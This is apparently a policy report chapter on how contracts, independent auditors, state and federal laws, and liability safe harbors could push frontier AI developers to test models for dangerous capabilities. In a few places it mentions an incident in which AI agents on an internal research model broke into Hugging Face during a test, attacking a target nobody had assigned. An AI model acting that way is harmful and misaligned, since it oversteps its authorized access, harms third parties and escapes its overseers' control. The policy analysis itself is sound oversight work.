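A clause aimed at dangerous capabilities would have to cover the underlying model and let testers remove the safeguards that hide what it can do. It would name the capabilities to be tested, including at least biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and let the government add others as models change. It would also have to require the developer to run the tests, because a company that only had to share existing results would have an incentive not to test.

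The developer would report the tools it gave the model, the number of attempts and the time its testers spent, so that officials could judge how thorough the testing was. A senior executive would certify that the report was complete and included the unfavorable results. A false certificate could then support a fraud claim, but only if the misstatement was material to the government's decision to pay, as the Supreme Court held in 2016. The Court also said that materiality is harder to show if officials keep paying despite knowing of a violation.

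Contracting officers cannot judge a virology test, so the full results would go to the Commerce Department's testing center or the NSA, which would have the authority and staff to repeat the tests. The developer would also have to report any dangerous capabilities it discovered later within a fixed period, perhaps the 72 hours that GSA allows for security incidents, even if nobody had been harmed. To keep that duty from discouraging further tests, the purchasing agency would promise not to cancel the contract merely for reporting a danger, as long as the developer put adequate safeguards in place.

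The hardest provision to negotiate would cover models that the developer does not release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on an internal research model, which a condition that applied only to products would not have covered. The government could refuse to buy anything from a frontier developer that did not also test its internal models, but the company would then have to weigh a federal contract against outside scrutiny of its most valuable research.

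## Certification by independent auditors

Contracting officers, customers and judges usually cannot tell a thorough dangerous-capability test from a quick one. Certification leaves that judgment to an outside specialist, who examines a developer or one of its models against a standard and states in writing whether it passes. Accountants check company accounts in much the same way, and laboratories test electrical goods.

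A trusted certificate could make a clean result valuable enough to justify the cost of a thorough test. This works only if the auditor can recognize a quick test and is willing to report it.

### From a standard to a certificate

Certification first requires a standard, which a legislature, a government agency, an international standards body, the auditor or even the developer could write. A standard that only requires testing whether a system can help with biological weapons leaves the developer free to run a weak test. A better standard specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the expertise of the testers, but it goes out of date faster.

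Certification also requires deciding who may act as an auditor. A government can keep a register of auditors who accept basic rules of conduct, or it can license only those who prove their competence. Licensing takes more work, because officials have to know enough about dangerous-capability tests to recognize a competent auditor.

The auditor's access then determines what it can check. It can check whether the developer's account is consistent from documents alone, and it can repeat some of the tests on the model as sold to the public. To judge the model's underlying ability, the auditor needs a version without safeguards, the records of the developer's own tests and a chance to question the staff who ran them.

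An auditor can judge whether a developer complied with its own framework or whether the framework was adequate. If a developer promises to ask each new model 200 written questions about virology, an auditor could check whether staff asked them and acted on the score, or judge whether written questions would reveal that the model can guide a novice through laboratory work. Compliance is easier to check, and two competent auditors will usually agree about it, but judging developers on compliance favors those that promise little. California's SB 53 makes compliance audits convenient because it already requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

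The effect of an unfavorable report depends on who reads it. If it goes only to the developer, the auditor is in practice a consultant. A regulator who receives the full text can act on it, while the public may learn very little from a summary that the developer has approved.

Certification may bring a developer good publicity, a government contract, evidence for use in court or permission to release a model. These rewards give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for an auditor who will grant it.

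### A certified company can have a dangerous model

The best-known AI certificate covers how a company manages its work on AI. It certifies compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. The standard requires an organization to have policies for AI, people responsible for them, a method for assessing risks, written records and a routine for correcting faults. An outside certification body checks that this management system exists and that staff follow it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

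The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A developer could find that its model helps people make nerve agents, record the risk, put a manager in charge of it and keep its certificate. Good management is still useful, because a company with poor records cannot show what it tested. But the certificate covers the organization rather than each model, and it lasts several years, during which a frontier developer may release a dozen models.

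To certify a model's risk, an auditor has to test a particular version and judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable. That judgment may no longer hold once the developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or changes its safeguards. It can also prove wrong without any change to the model, if researchers discover a better way to elicit its abilities.

California's new law on independent verification organizations (IVOs) directs officials to accept existing reports that meet its requirements, so companies may be able to reuse some management audits. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, this could save money for companies that have already had ISO 42001 audits, although someone would have to identify what those audits don't cover. They would leave out nearly all of the testing for dangerous capabilities.

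### California's registry and voluntary IVOs

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

From January 1, 2029, anyone must register before offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen does not clearly fit that definition, so unregistered specialists could probably keep running such tests.

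Registered auditors must turn down clients if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, and members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. According to the law firm's summary on Mondaq, auditors also cannot review their own earlier work and must keep their records for at least ten years.

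Legislators weakened one of AB 1405's rules on auditors' employment. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit. Frontier developers hire from the same small group of specialists, so an auditor might reasonably see a client as a future employer.

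SB 813 leaves much of the standard to the auditors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, and California's Government Operations Agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. The agency must consider the applicant's technical expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an auditor or ending its designation.

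The bill originally gave the state a larger role. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the June version would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and all the other uses of AI. The final law drops the commission and requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

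Hiring an IVO is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The state does not endorse a model that passes, though a court may treat the audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

SB 813 also gives the state no automatic access to the findings. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, but only about its methods, governance, funding and any changes to its application. An IVO that discovered that a model helps people make biological weapons could meet this requirement without mentioning it. This makes hiring an IVO safer for a developer that fears disclosure, but it also means the law adds little to what officials know about dangerous capabilities.

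### The new deadlines and the November proposals

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom told the agency to carry them out sooner. Summaries of his order differ on the date for the registry, and the one on Mondaq gives two dates for it. The text of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* sets these deadlines:

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and procedures for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
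| Open the auditor registry | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Recommend stronger safety laws | None | November 16, 2026 |

Under the order, the ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029. No organization can yet hold the IVO designation, because the agency has until May to explain how to apply.

Newsom had asked the agency to consider placing IVOs inside developers' laboratories and having them verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file under state law. The agency delivered its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, by the deadline, and Newsom released them two days later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.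 UA.News reported that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and have enough access to the models to carry them out.

The proposals would turn a voluntary service into something like an inspectorate. Officials could revoke the license of an IVO that lacked independence or skill. CalMatters also reported a recommendation that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations instead of letting companies choose their own.

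None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But in the written statement CalMatters quoted, he mentions "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority," not compulsory audits. California's legislators have repeatedly dropped audit requirements before passing AI bills. For example, one version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General.

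Public opinion may make the next attempt easier. In a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. The July attack on Hugging Face may have increased support since then.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

Illinois has gone further than California. Its SB 315, which legislators passed in May 2026 and the governor later signed, requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The auditor must have all the material reasonably necessary for the audit and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it did not comply, and how well its internal controls work.

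The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of the bill before the governor signed it. In that version, the report also lists the auditor's staff, methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, while developers publish a high-level summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

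Illinois will give officials an outside auditor's account of whether a developer kept its promises, which SB 53 does not. The auditor should notice if a developer promised a month of biological testing but tested for only an afternoon. But the law mainly requires auditors to check compliance, and they need not decide whether the developer's framework would identify a dangerous model.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, every large frontier developer would hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year to check its compliance and assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The IVO would have access to staff, records and unredacted documents. A federal center would license the IVOs,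 receive their findings, refer violations for enforcement and discipline bad auditors.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) also relies on licensed IVOs and has tiers. Tiers can make auditing more practical by reserving the most expensive scrutiny for the most capable models. The bill has not become law, but it has support from both parties. Obernolte backs it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called in September for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

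Experts disagree about how legal requirements affect the quality of audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, said that strong requirements could stop companies from testing just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. They could both be right, since a legal minimum would improve the weakest developers' testing but might also lead careful developers to do no more than the law requires.

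### Offers from the companies

Anthropic has called for compulsory outside evaluation. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that a qualified third party should test them for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for the ability to automate AI research. A framework the company published at the same time would give evaluators access to its unredacted risk report, its system cards and its most capable models.

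The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions and whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. Readers of published safety reports often cannot tell whether redacted material is a trade secret or an alarming test result. The evaluator, having read both versions, could tell them whether the missing material matters. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what it liked, including criticism of how the developer behaved during the review.

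The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated, which is still only a company's proposal, would set a 72-hour reporting deadline for evaluators. This would prevent the developer from delaying bad news for months by disputing a report's wording. The deadline would do most to reveal dangerous capabilities if it ran from the discovery of a danger, even if nobody had been harmed.

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give these evaluators employee-like access to its systems. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and see results that someone arriving shortly before release would miss. They could also notice which tests the company decided not to run, which is hard to learn from a finished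 report.

Each company can interpret these promises for itself. A promise would be more binding if the company wrote it into the framework it publishes under SB 53, because California could then fine the company for breaking it, at least until the company revised the framework.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force."

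The accord is useful mainly because it makes appointing an outside auditor normal, even for companies that opposed regulation. A signatory that refuses to appoint one now has to explain why. But if the auditor checks only whether internal controls exist, the public would learn little more than it does from an ISO 42001 certificate.

### Private regulators or a government agency

California's proposals resemble an earlier proposal in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, sat on the four-member panel that advised California in November. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

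In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk. Private regulators develop ways to achieve it and apply for licenses. Each developer must choose a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The regulators compete for customers by finding cheaper or less disruptive methods. The government checks whether the regulators achieve the outcome and withdraws the licenses of those that don't.

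An attraction of private regulators is that they can revise a test as soon as a new technique appears, while a government agency may need a year to change a regulation. They can also pay salaries closer to those at frontier developers. Competition between regulators could also lower D, the cost of delay and safeguards, if one of them found a safe way to release a model sooner.

However, developers may prefer a lenient regulator to an efficient one, and the two can look identical until something goes wrong. The government has to measure outcomes well enough to tell them apart, which is difficult for catastrophes because a regulator that approves dangerous models may have a perfect record for years. The threat to withdraw a regulator's license is also weak if only two regulators exist and every developer depends on one of them.

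SB 813 leaves out two essential parts of this design. California has not set an outcome for IVOs to achieve, and developers do not have to hire an IVO. The November recommendations would add a standard and an obligation to be audited. If the state assigned the auditors, they would compete much less for customers by offering lenient audits.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has argued for review by a government agency instead of private auditors. An agency does not depend on developers for business. Congress could give it the power to demand records and models, and its staff could use classified information about real attacks. Voters and courts could also hold it to account more directly than they could a private company.

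An agency that tested models itself would need far more money and protection from political pressure than CAISI, the federal testing center, now has. Private auditors would face the same political pressure if the same officials controlled their licenses. A government could let private auditors run most of the tests and have its own staff repeat a sample of them. That would cost less than having an agency test every model, and it would give auditors a reason to be careful.

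### Whether an auditor reports bad news about its client

Auditors say they feel pressure from developers. Rif Saurous, who works for the testing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said they had to be careful because they wanted developers to let them back in. Neither described an auditor suppressing a dangerous finding.

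An auditor that wants more work from a developer could have a financial reason to soften its reports. Suppose it expects $10 million in profit from future work for the developer, and reporting a dangerous capability would raise the chance of losing that work by 40 percentage points. Reporting the capability would then cost the auditor $4 million in expected profit, a loss it could avoid by softening the report if nobody found out.

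If an auditor would lose $4 million by reporting honestly, and a dishonest report has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, honesty is cheaper only if being caught would cost the auditor more than $80 million. Few testing organizations have that much to lose. If a second tester raises the chance of discovery to 50 percent, the threshold falls to $8 million. A government could also remove the $4 million cost of honesty by choosing the auditor itself, because the developer could no longer punish an unfavorable report by hiring someone else.

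These figures are invented, but economists have tested the remedies in a real market. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to submit annual pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. They left about half under the usual system and made several changes for the rest:

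- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool
- independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent, so the auditors had missed at least seven out of eight violations. Many of their false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were choosing convenient numbers and not simply measuring badly.

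The changes made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters reduced theirs the most. Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state.

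The state had certified its auditors before the trial began, but they still reported what their customers wanted. Certification alone may likewise not be enough to make AI auditors report accurately. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which of them had the most effect.

Nobody has adopted the whole package for AI:

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
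|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Engineers who repeat some measurements |
| California's SB 813 | Developer | Developer | State agency, which can end the designation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer | Developer | State officials, who can read the report |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Federal center, which reviews the findings |
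| California's November proposals | Possibly the state | Developer | State regulators, who receive unredacted findings |
| Anthropic's June framework | Developer | Possibly a government or a pooled fund | Readers of the published review |

SB 813 allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. This bars a company from paying extra for a favorable report, but the company can still decline to rehire an auditor that writes a damning one. The federal draft has the same weakness, although officials who received every report could compare auditors and investigate one that never found a problem.

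Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, wants companies and governments to pay for audits through a common fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The fund would help only if developers could no longer choose their auditors. Otherwise, auditors would have almost as much reason to please them as before. California's proposal to have the state assign auditors addresses this problem more directly, even if developers still pay for the audits.

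AI policy neglects re-checking more than any other part of the Gujarat design. Re-checking should be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can preserve a model exactly as the auditor saw it and let a second team repeat the test, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. It is harder in another respect, because a second team that finds a dangerous ability that the first team missed may have tried longer or had a better idea. The government would need detailed records of the first test to tell whether the auditor was dishonest or unlucky.

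In Gujarat, an auditor who lost one plant could work for hundreds of others. An AI auditor may have only five or six possible clients and could lose a fifth of its business if one left. Assignment by a neutral party is therefore more valuable for AI than it was for factories, but officials would need enough competent auditors to choose from.

### Shortages of auditors and access to models

California business groups opposing AB 1405 wrote in 2025 that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent." They had a reason to exaggerate, but the shortage is real. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues recommend that assessors have expertise in fields as different as privacy, mental health and cybersecurity, and that they examine the incentives inside the company as well as its technology. An audit for dangerous capabilities also needs specialists in biological and chemical weapons. Few organizations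 have all these people, and developers can usually pay them more.

Demand for audits will grow before the supply of auditors does. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the federal draft would require two a year for each large developer. Five such developers would need only ten audits a year, but if they release models at about the same time, the same virologists will have several urgent jobs at once, and their clients will press them to finish quickly.

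New firms also need access to frontier models to show that they can test them, but developers have little reason to give it to a firm with no track record. A license that requires years of experience would make this problem worse. In a September letter, at least 200 researchers and evaluators suggested that developers give several evaluation groups access on the same terms as their own safety employees. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Sharing results would also let a small firm build a reputation.

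Public money could help such firms survive until they have clients. Anthropic's framework proposes government or pooled funding and support for new evaluators. California's November report recommends a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, with the money going to CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Cheaper computing could help small auditors run large tests, but the surcharge would make each audit more expensive. The higher price would matter mainly where the state hopes developers will choose to pay for extra testing, since they would have to buy legally required audits anyway.

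Developers have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access to their models. An auditor could leak trade secrets, let a copy of the model be stolen or publish a method that helps an attacker. Working on the developer's premises and computers removes some of these risks because the model stays there, but it also gives the developer more control over the audit. A company that can switch off an auditor's account or decide which employees the auditor meets can influence the result without editing the report. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period and require the auditor to list everything it requested but did not receive.

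Internal models need this protection most. SB 813's criteria refer to a model "in operation," which may not cover one still in training, and an annual compliance audit could come months after a dangerous experiment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that lasted only a few days. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs might have seen the attack as it happened, if OpenAI had told the evaluator about the test.

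## Liability relief in exchange for transparency

A developer that lets outsiders examine its models creates evidence that victims could later use against it. Lawmakers can offset that risk with a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from some legal consequence if the company meets certain conditions. The company would test its models and publish information about them, and in return it would owe less, or nothing, if one of them caused harm. The government spends almost nothing on this reward, but victims receive less compensation.

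Liability relief is valuable only to a developer that expects to lose lawsuits without it, and nobody knows how likely frontier developers are to lose.

### What a developer could owe today

Most victims would probably sue for negligence. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Courts have not settled what reasonable care requires of a company training a frontier model. A jury might judge the developer's conduct against its competitors' practices, its own published framework or a statute such as SB 53, and could reach a different answer depending on which standard it used.

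Causation may be harder to prove. If a terrorist uses a model to make a nerve agent, the developer will argue that the terrorist caused the deaths and could have found the instructions elsewhere. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for another person's crime if the company should have foreseen it. A test result that predicted the crime would help victims prove that the developer should have foreseen it.

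Victims of a defective design or a missing warning can also sue under product liability law, in some cases without proving carelessness. American courts developed this law for physical goods and have often declined to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The parties settled before an appeals court could rule on whether software is a product. The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software as one and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

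A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains. This could matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where agents attacked a target that nobody had given them, though the developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502*, a proposal, would apply product liability to AI developers and to some businesses that substantially change or deliberately misuse their products.

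This uncertainty affects L, the part of the harm that the developer would pay for. The worked example put L at $2 billion of a $20 billion harm, but a lawyer could defend a figure near zero or near the full amount. Some companies might want relief mainly to narrow that range, because a risk that nobody can estimate is expensive to insure.

### Forms of relief, from strongest to weakest

Immunity is the strongest protection, because a victim recovers nothing even after proving the developer was careless. An affirmative defense can have the same result, but the developer must prove it met the conditions. If a certificate is enough to prove this, the defense differs little from immunity.

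Under a rebuttable presumption of care, the court assumes that the developer acted carefully until the victim produces evidence that it did not. A damages cap limits the amount the developer pays but does not change whether it is at fault. The weakest form of relief lets judges and juries consider an audit along with the other evidence.

This order can change with the size of the harm. After a $20 billion disaster, a developer would much rather have a $100 million liability cap than a rebuttable presumption, which one good expert witness could overcome.

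The table compares AI proposals with the SAFETY Act, a 2002 federal law on anti-terrorism technology.

| Form of relief | Example | What earns it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Federal RISE Act (proposed) | Publishing model documentation and keeping it current | Recklessness or a late update |
| Immunity | Illinois SB 3444 (proposed) | Publishing a safety protocol and a report, and following the protocol until release | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly |
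| Affirmative defense | California SB 813, March 2025 draft | Certification by an approved private body | Intentional misconduct |
| Rebuttable presumption | California SB 813, May 2025 draft | Certification by an approved private body | Contrary evidence |
| Damages cap | SAFETY Act | Government approval of the technology, plus insurance | A significant change without approval |
| Evidence the court may weigh | California SB 813 as enacted | An audit that follows a recognized standard | Nothing, because it guarantees no protection |

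### The RISE Act and professional users

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. Her office's *Rise Act Text* would make developers immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client.

To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment. According to VentureBeat, the model card covers training data, evaluation methods, performance and limitations, and the specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior. The text published by the U.S. Congress lets the developer redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety from the specification, and requires a written justification for each redaction. The developer would also have to tell professionals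 about the product's known limitations and the ways it can fail.

According to VentureBeat, developers would have 30 days to update their documents after releasing a new version or discovering a flaw, and would lose the immunity if they missed the deadline. A similar rule for dangerous capabilities would fill the gap that SB 53 leaves after a model's release, although the deadline wouldn't apply to a developer that never looked for flaws.

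As written, the RISE Act would do little to encourage dangerous-capability tests, because it covers mistakes made when professionals use AI to serve clients, such as a wrong diagnosis, and not misuse such as a terrorist making a nerve agent. Senator Lummis denied that the bill creates blanket immunity, and her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) stresses that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee a year after its introduction, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*.

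### Illinois's proposed shield for catastrophes

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which State Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026 as SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms." These were the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, involving either a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Ordinary law would still have applied to smaller harms, so a developer could have owed damages for a disaster just below these thresholds but not for a larger one.

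In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until release, and publish a report summarizing its test results when it released the model. The protocol had to describe tests, thresholds and safeguards, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. Developers could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information without giving reasons.

The bill also let developers skip these steps for a new model if they did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" between its capabilities or risks and those of a model they had already evaluated. A developer that had avoided looking closely at the new model would have found it easier to foresee no difference, although a court could have asked whether that belief was reasonable.

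The exception for recklessness could have discouraged testing too. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a risk, so a thorough test that revealed a dangerous capability would have given victims their best evidence of recklessness. A developer that had run only a quick test could more easily have claimed not to know of the risk. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the bill set "the bar very low" for developers (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

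The immunity would also have produced little new information from large developers. The bill treated a company as compliant if it met another state's substantially similar requirements, and California had required large developers to publish frameworks and test summaries since January.

A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify for immunity by accepting the European Union's code of practice or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's frontier models and let the government publish information about its evaluations of released models. Immunity from billion-dollar claims would have been a much larger reward for accepting government testing than anything federal officials now offer. However, the agency did not have to publish anything or conclude that the model was safe.

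OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis reported that Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261, a rival bill without the liability shield. In May, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* cited developments in Illinois as a sign that OpenAI had noticed that the political mood was shifting.

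SB 3444 never reached a floor vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline several times before sending it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, and lists no later action as of mid-June. Legislators instead passed SB 315, which requires annual audits, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Illinois therefore got published frameworks and audits by requiring them, and a detailed summary of SB 315 by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no liability shield.

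### How California's SB 813 lost its defense

California's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs) originally offered developers a much larger reward than the version legislators enacted. Under the March 2025 version, a private body approved by the Attorney General could have certified an AI model or application. Certification would have been a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct.

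The Senate Judiciary Committee described the defense as "near total immunity." It protected businesses that used a certified product as well as the company that built it. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, and although the state could withdraw the certifier's authority, that would not compensate them.

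The committee argued that immunity would give certified developers less reason to look for risks. It would also discourage businesses using certified products from examining the dangers, because knowing about them might help victims prove intent. Certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards. A coalition of advocacy groups added that the defense would still apply while a certifier was withdrawing a certificate, because only the model's status at the time of the injury counted.

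Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, thought the defense was unnecessary. It argued that companies could already tell a court they had followed a good standard, and that they did not deserve protection for following a bad one. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, also opposed the bill, but they objected to vague standards and to the industry's limited role in writing them.

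Senator McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption protected only developers, and victims could overcome it with contrary evidence. It might have changed little, because victims suing for negligence already have to produce evidence of carelessness. It would probably have helped developers mainly by persuading juries and encouraging cheaper settlements.

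Even this weaker version stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which warned of costs to the courts and the Justice Department and held the bill on May 23, 2025, according to Plural Policy. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* records that McNerney amended the bill again on January 5, 2026, and the digest on CalMatters shows that this version removed the presumption. The Senate floor analysis gives no reason for the removal, but the change addressed one of the main objections from consumer groups. The Senate passed the bill later that month.

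TechNet then complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives." Developers would volunteer for scrutiny mainly to win the trust of customers and public buyers. The Judiciary Committee had suggested that this trust might be enough of an incentive.

The Assembly committee added the current liability clause in July, among amendments responding to comments from interested groups. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The clause does not require the model to have passed. A developer could cite an audit as evidence of care, while a victim could argue that the developer had learned of the danger from the same audit. The clause may give a developer that expects unfavorable results another reason not to hire an IVO.

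### Other safe harbors in state and federal law

Several states protect companies that follow recognized standards, but mostly from state enforcement. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. It also protects a company that finds a violation through internal review while substantially following the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Unlike most safe harbors, the act rewards companies for looking for problems. However, it mainly bans AI built for purposes such as encouraging crime or self-harm, and its protection applies to penalties sought by the state's attorney general. Victims can still sue under other laws.

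As first passed, Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI offered a similar defense to companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The act concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A comparable defense for catastrophic harm could protect a company with a dangerous model, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers only how a company manages its AI work.

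Ohio's 2018 data protection law is closer to a bargain over private lawsuits. It gives companies a defense against certain claims over data breaches if they followed a recognized cybersecurity framework. There is little public evidence on whether the law led companies to improve their security. Cybersecurity frameworks also list controls that an expert can check, while there is no equally settled list of methods for finding dangerous capabilities.

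Recent federal proposals offer frontier developers little relief from liability for catastrophic harm. The Assembly committee's summary of the Great American AI Act draft describes audits, licensing and enforcement but no liability shield. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would expand liability by creating a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems.

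### When relief would lead a developer to test

In the worked example, a developer that does not test expects to pay 0.5 percent of L. One that tests expects to pay $25 million plus 0.15 percent of L for the remaining risk, or only the $25 million if it receives full liability relief.

| L, the developer's share of the harm | No test | Test, no relief | Test, half of L forgiven | Test, full relief |
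|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $10 million | $28 million | $26.5 million | $25 million |
| $6 billion | $30 million | $34 million | $29.5 million | $25 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $40 million | $32.5 million | $25 million |

Full relief changes the developer's decision about testing only if L is between $5 billion and about $7.1 billion. If L is $2 billion, full relief saves the developer only $3 million, and testing still costs more than not testing. If L is $10 billion, it saves $15 million, but the developer would have tested without it. The enacted version of SB 813 would have a much smaller effect. If an audit reduced expected damages by a tenth, it would save the developer $300,000 when L is $2 billion.

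These figures assume that the developer adds safeguards after a bad result, but full relief also removes its financial reason to do so. At $10 billion, a developer that knows its model has the capability would spend $200 million on delay and safeguards to avoid $350 million in expected payouts. With immunity, it would have no payouts to avoid. If the law required only a test and a published result, the developer could spend $5 million to qualify for immunity and then release the model without safeguards. Society's expected cost would rise from $55 million to $105 million.

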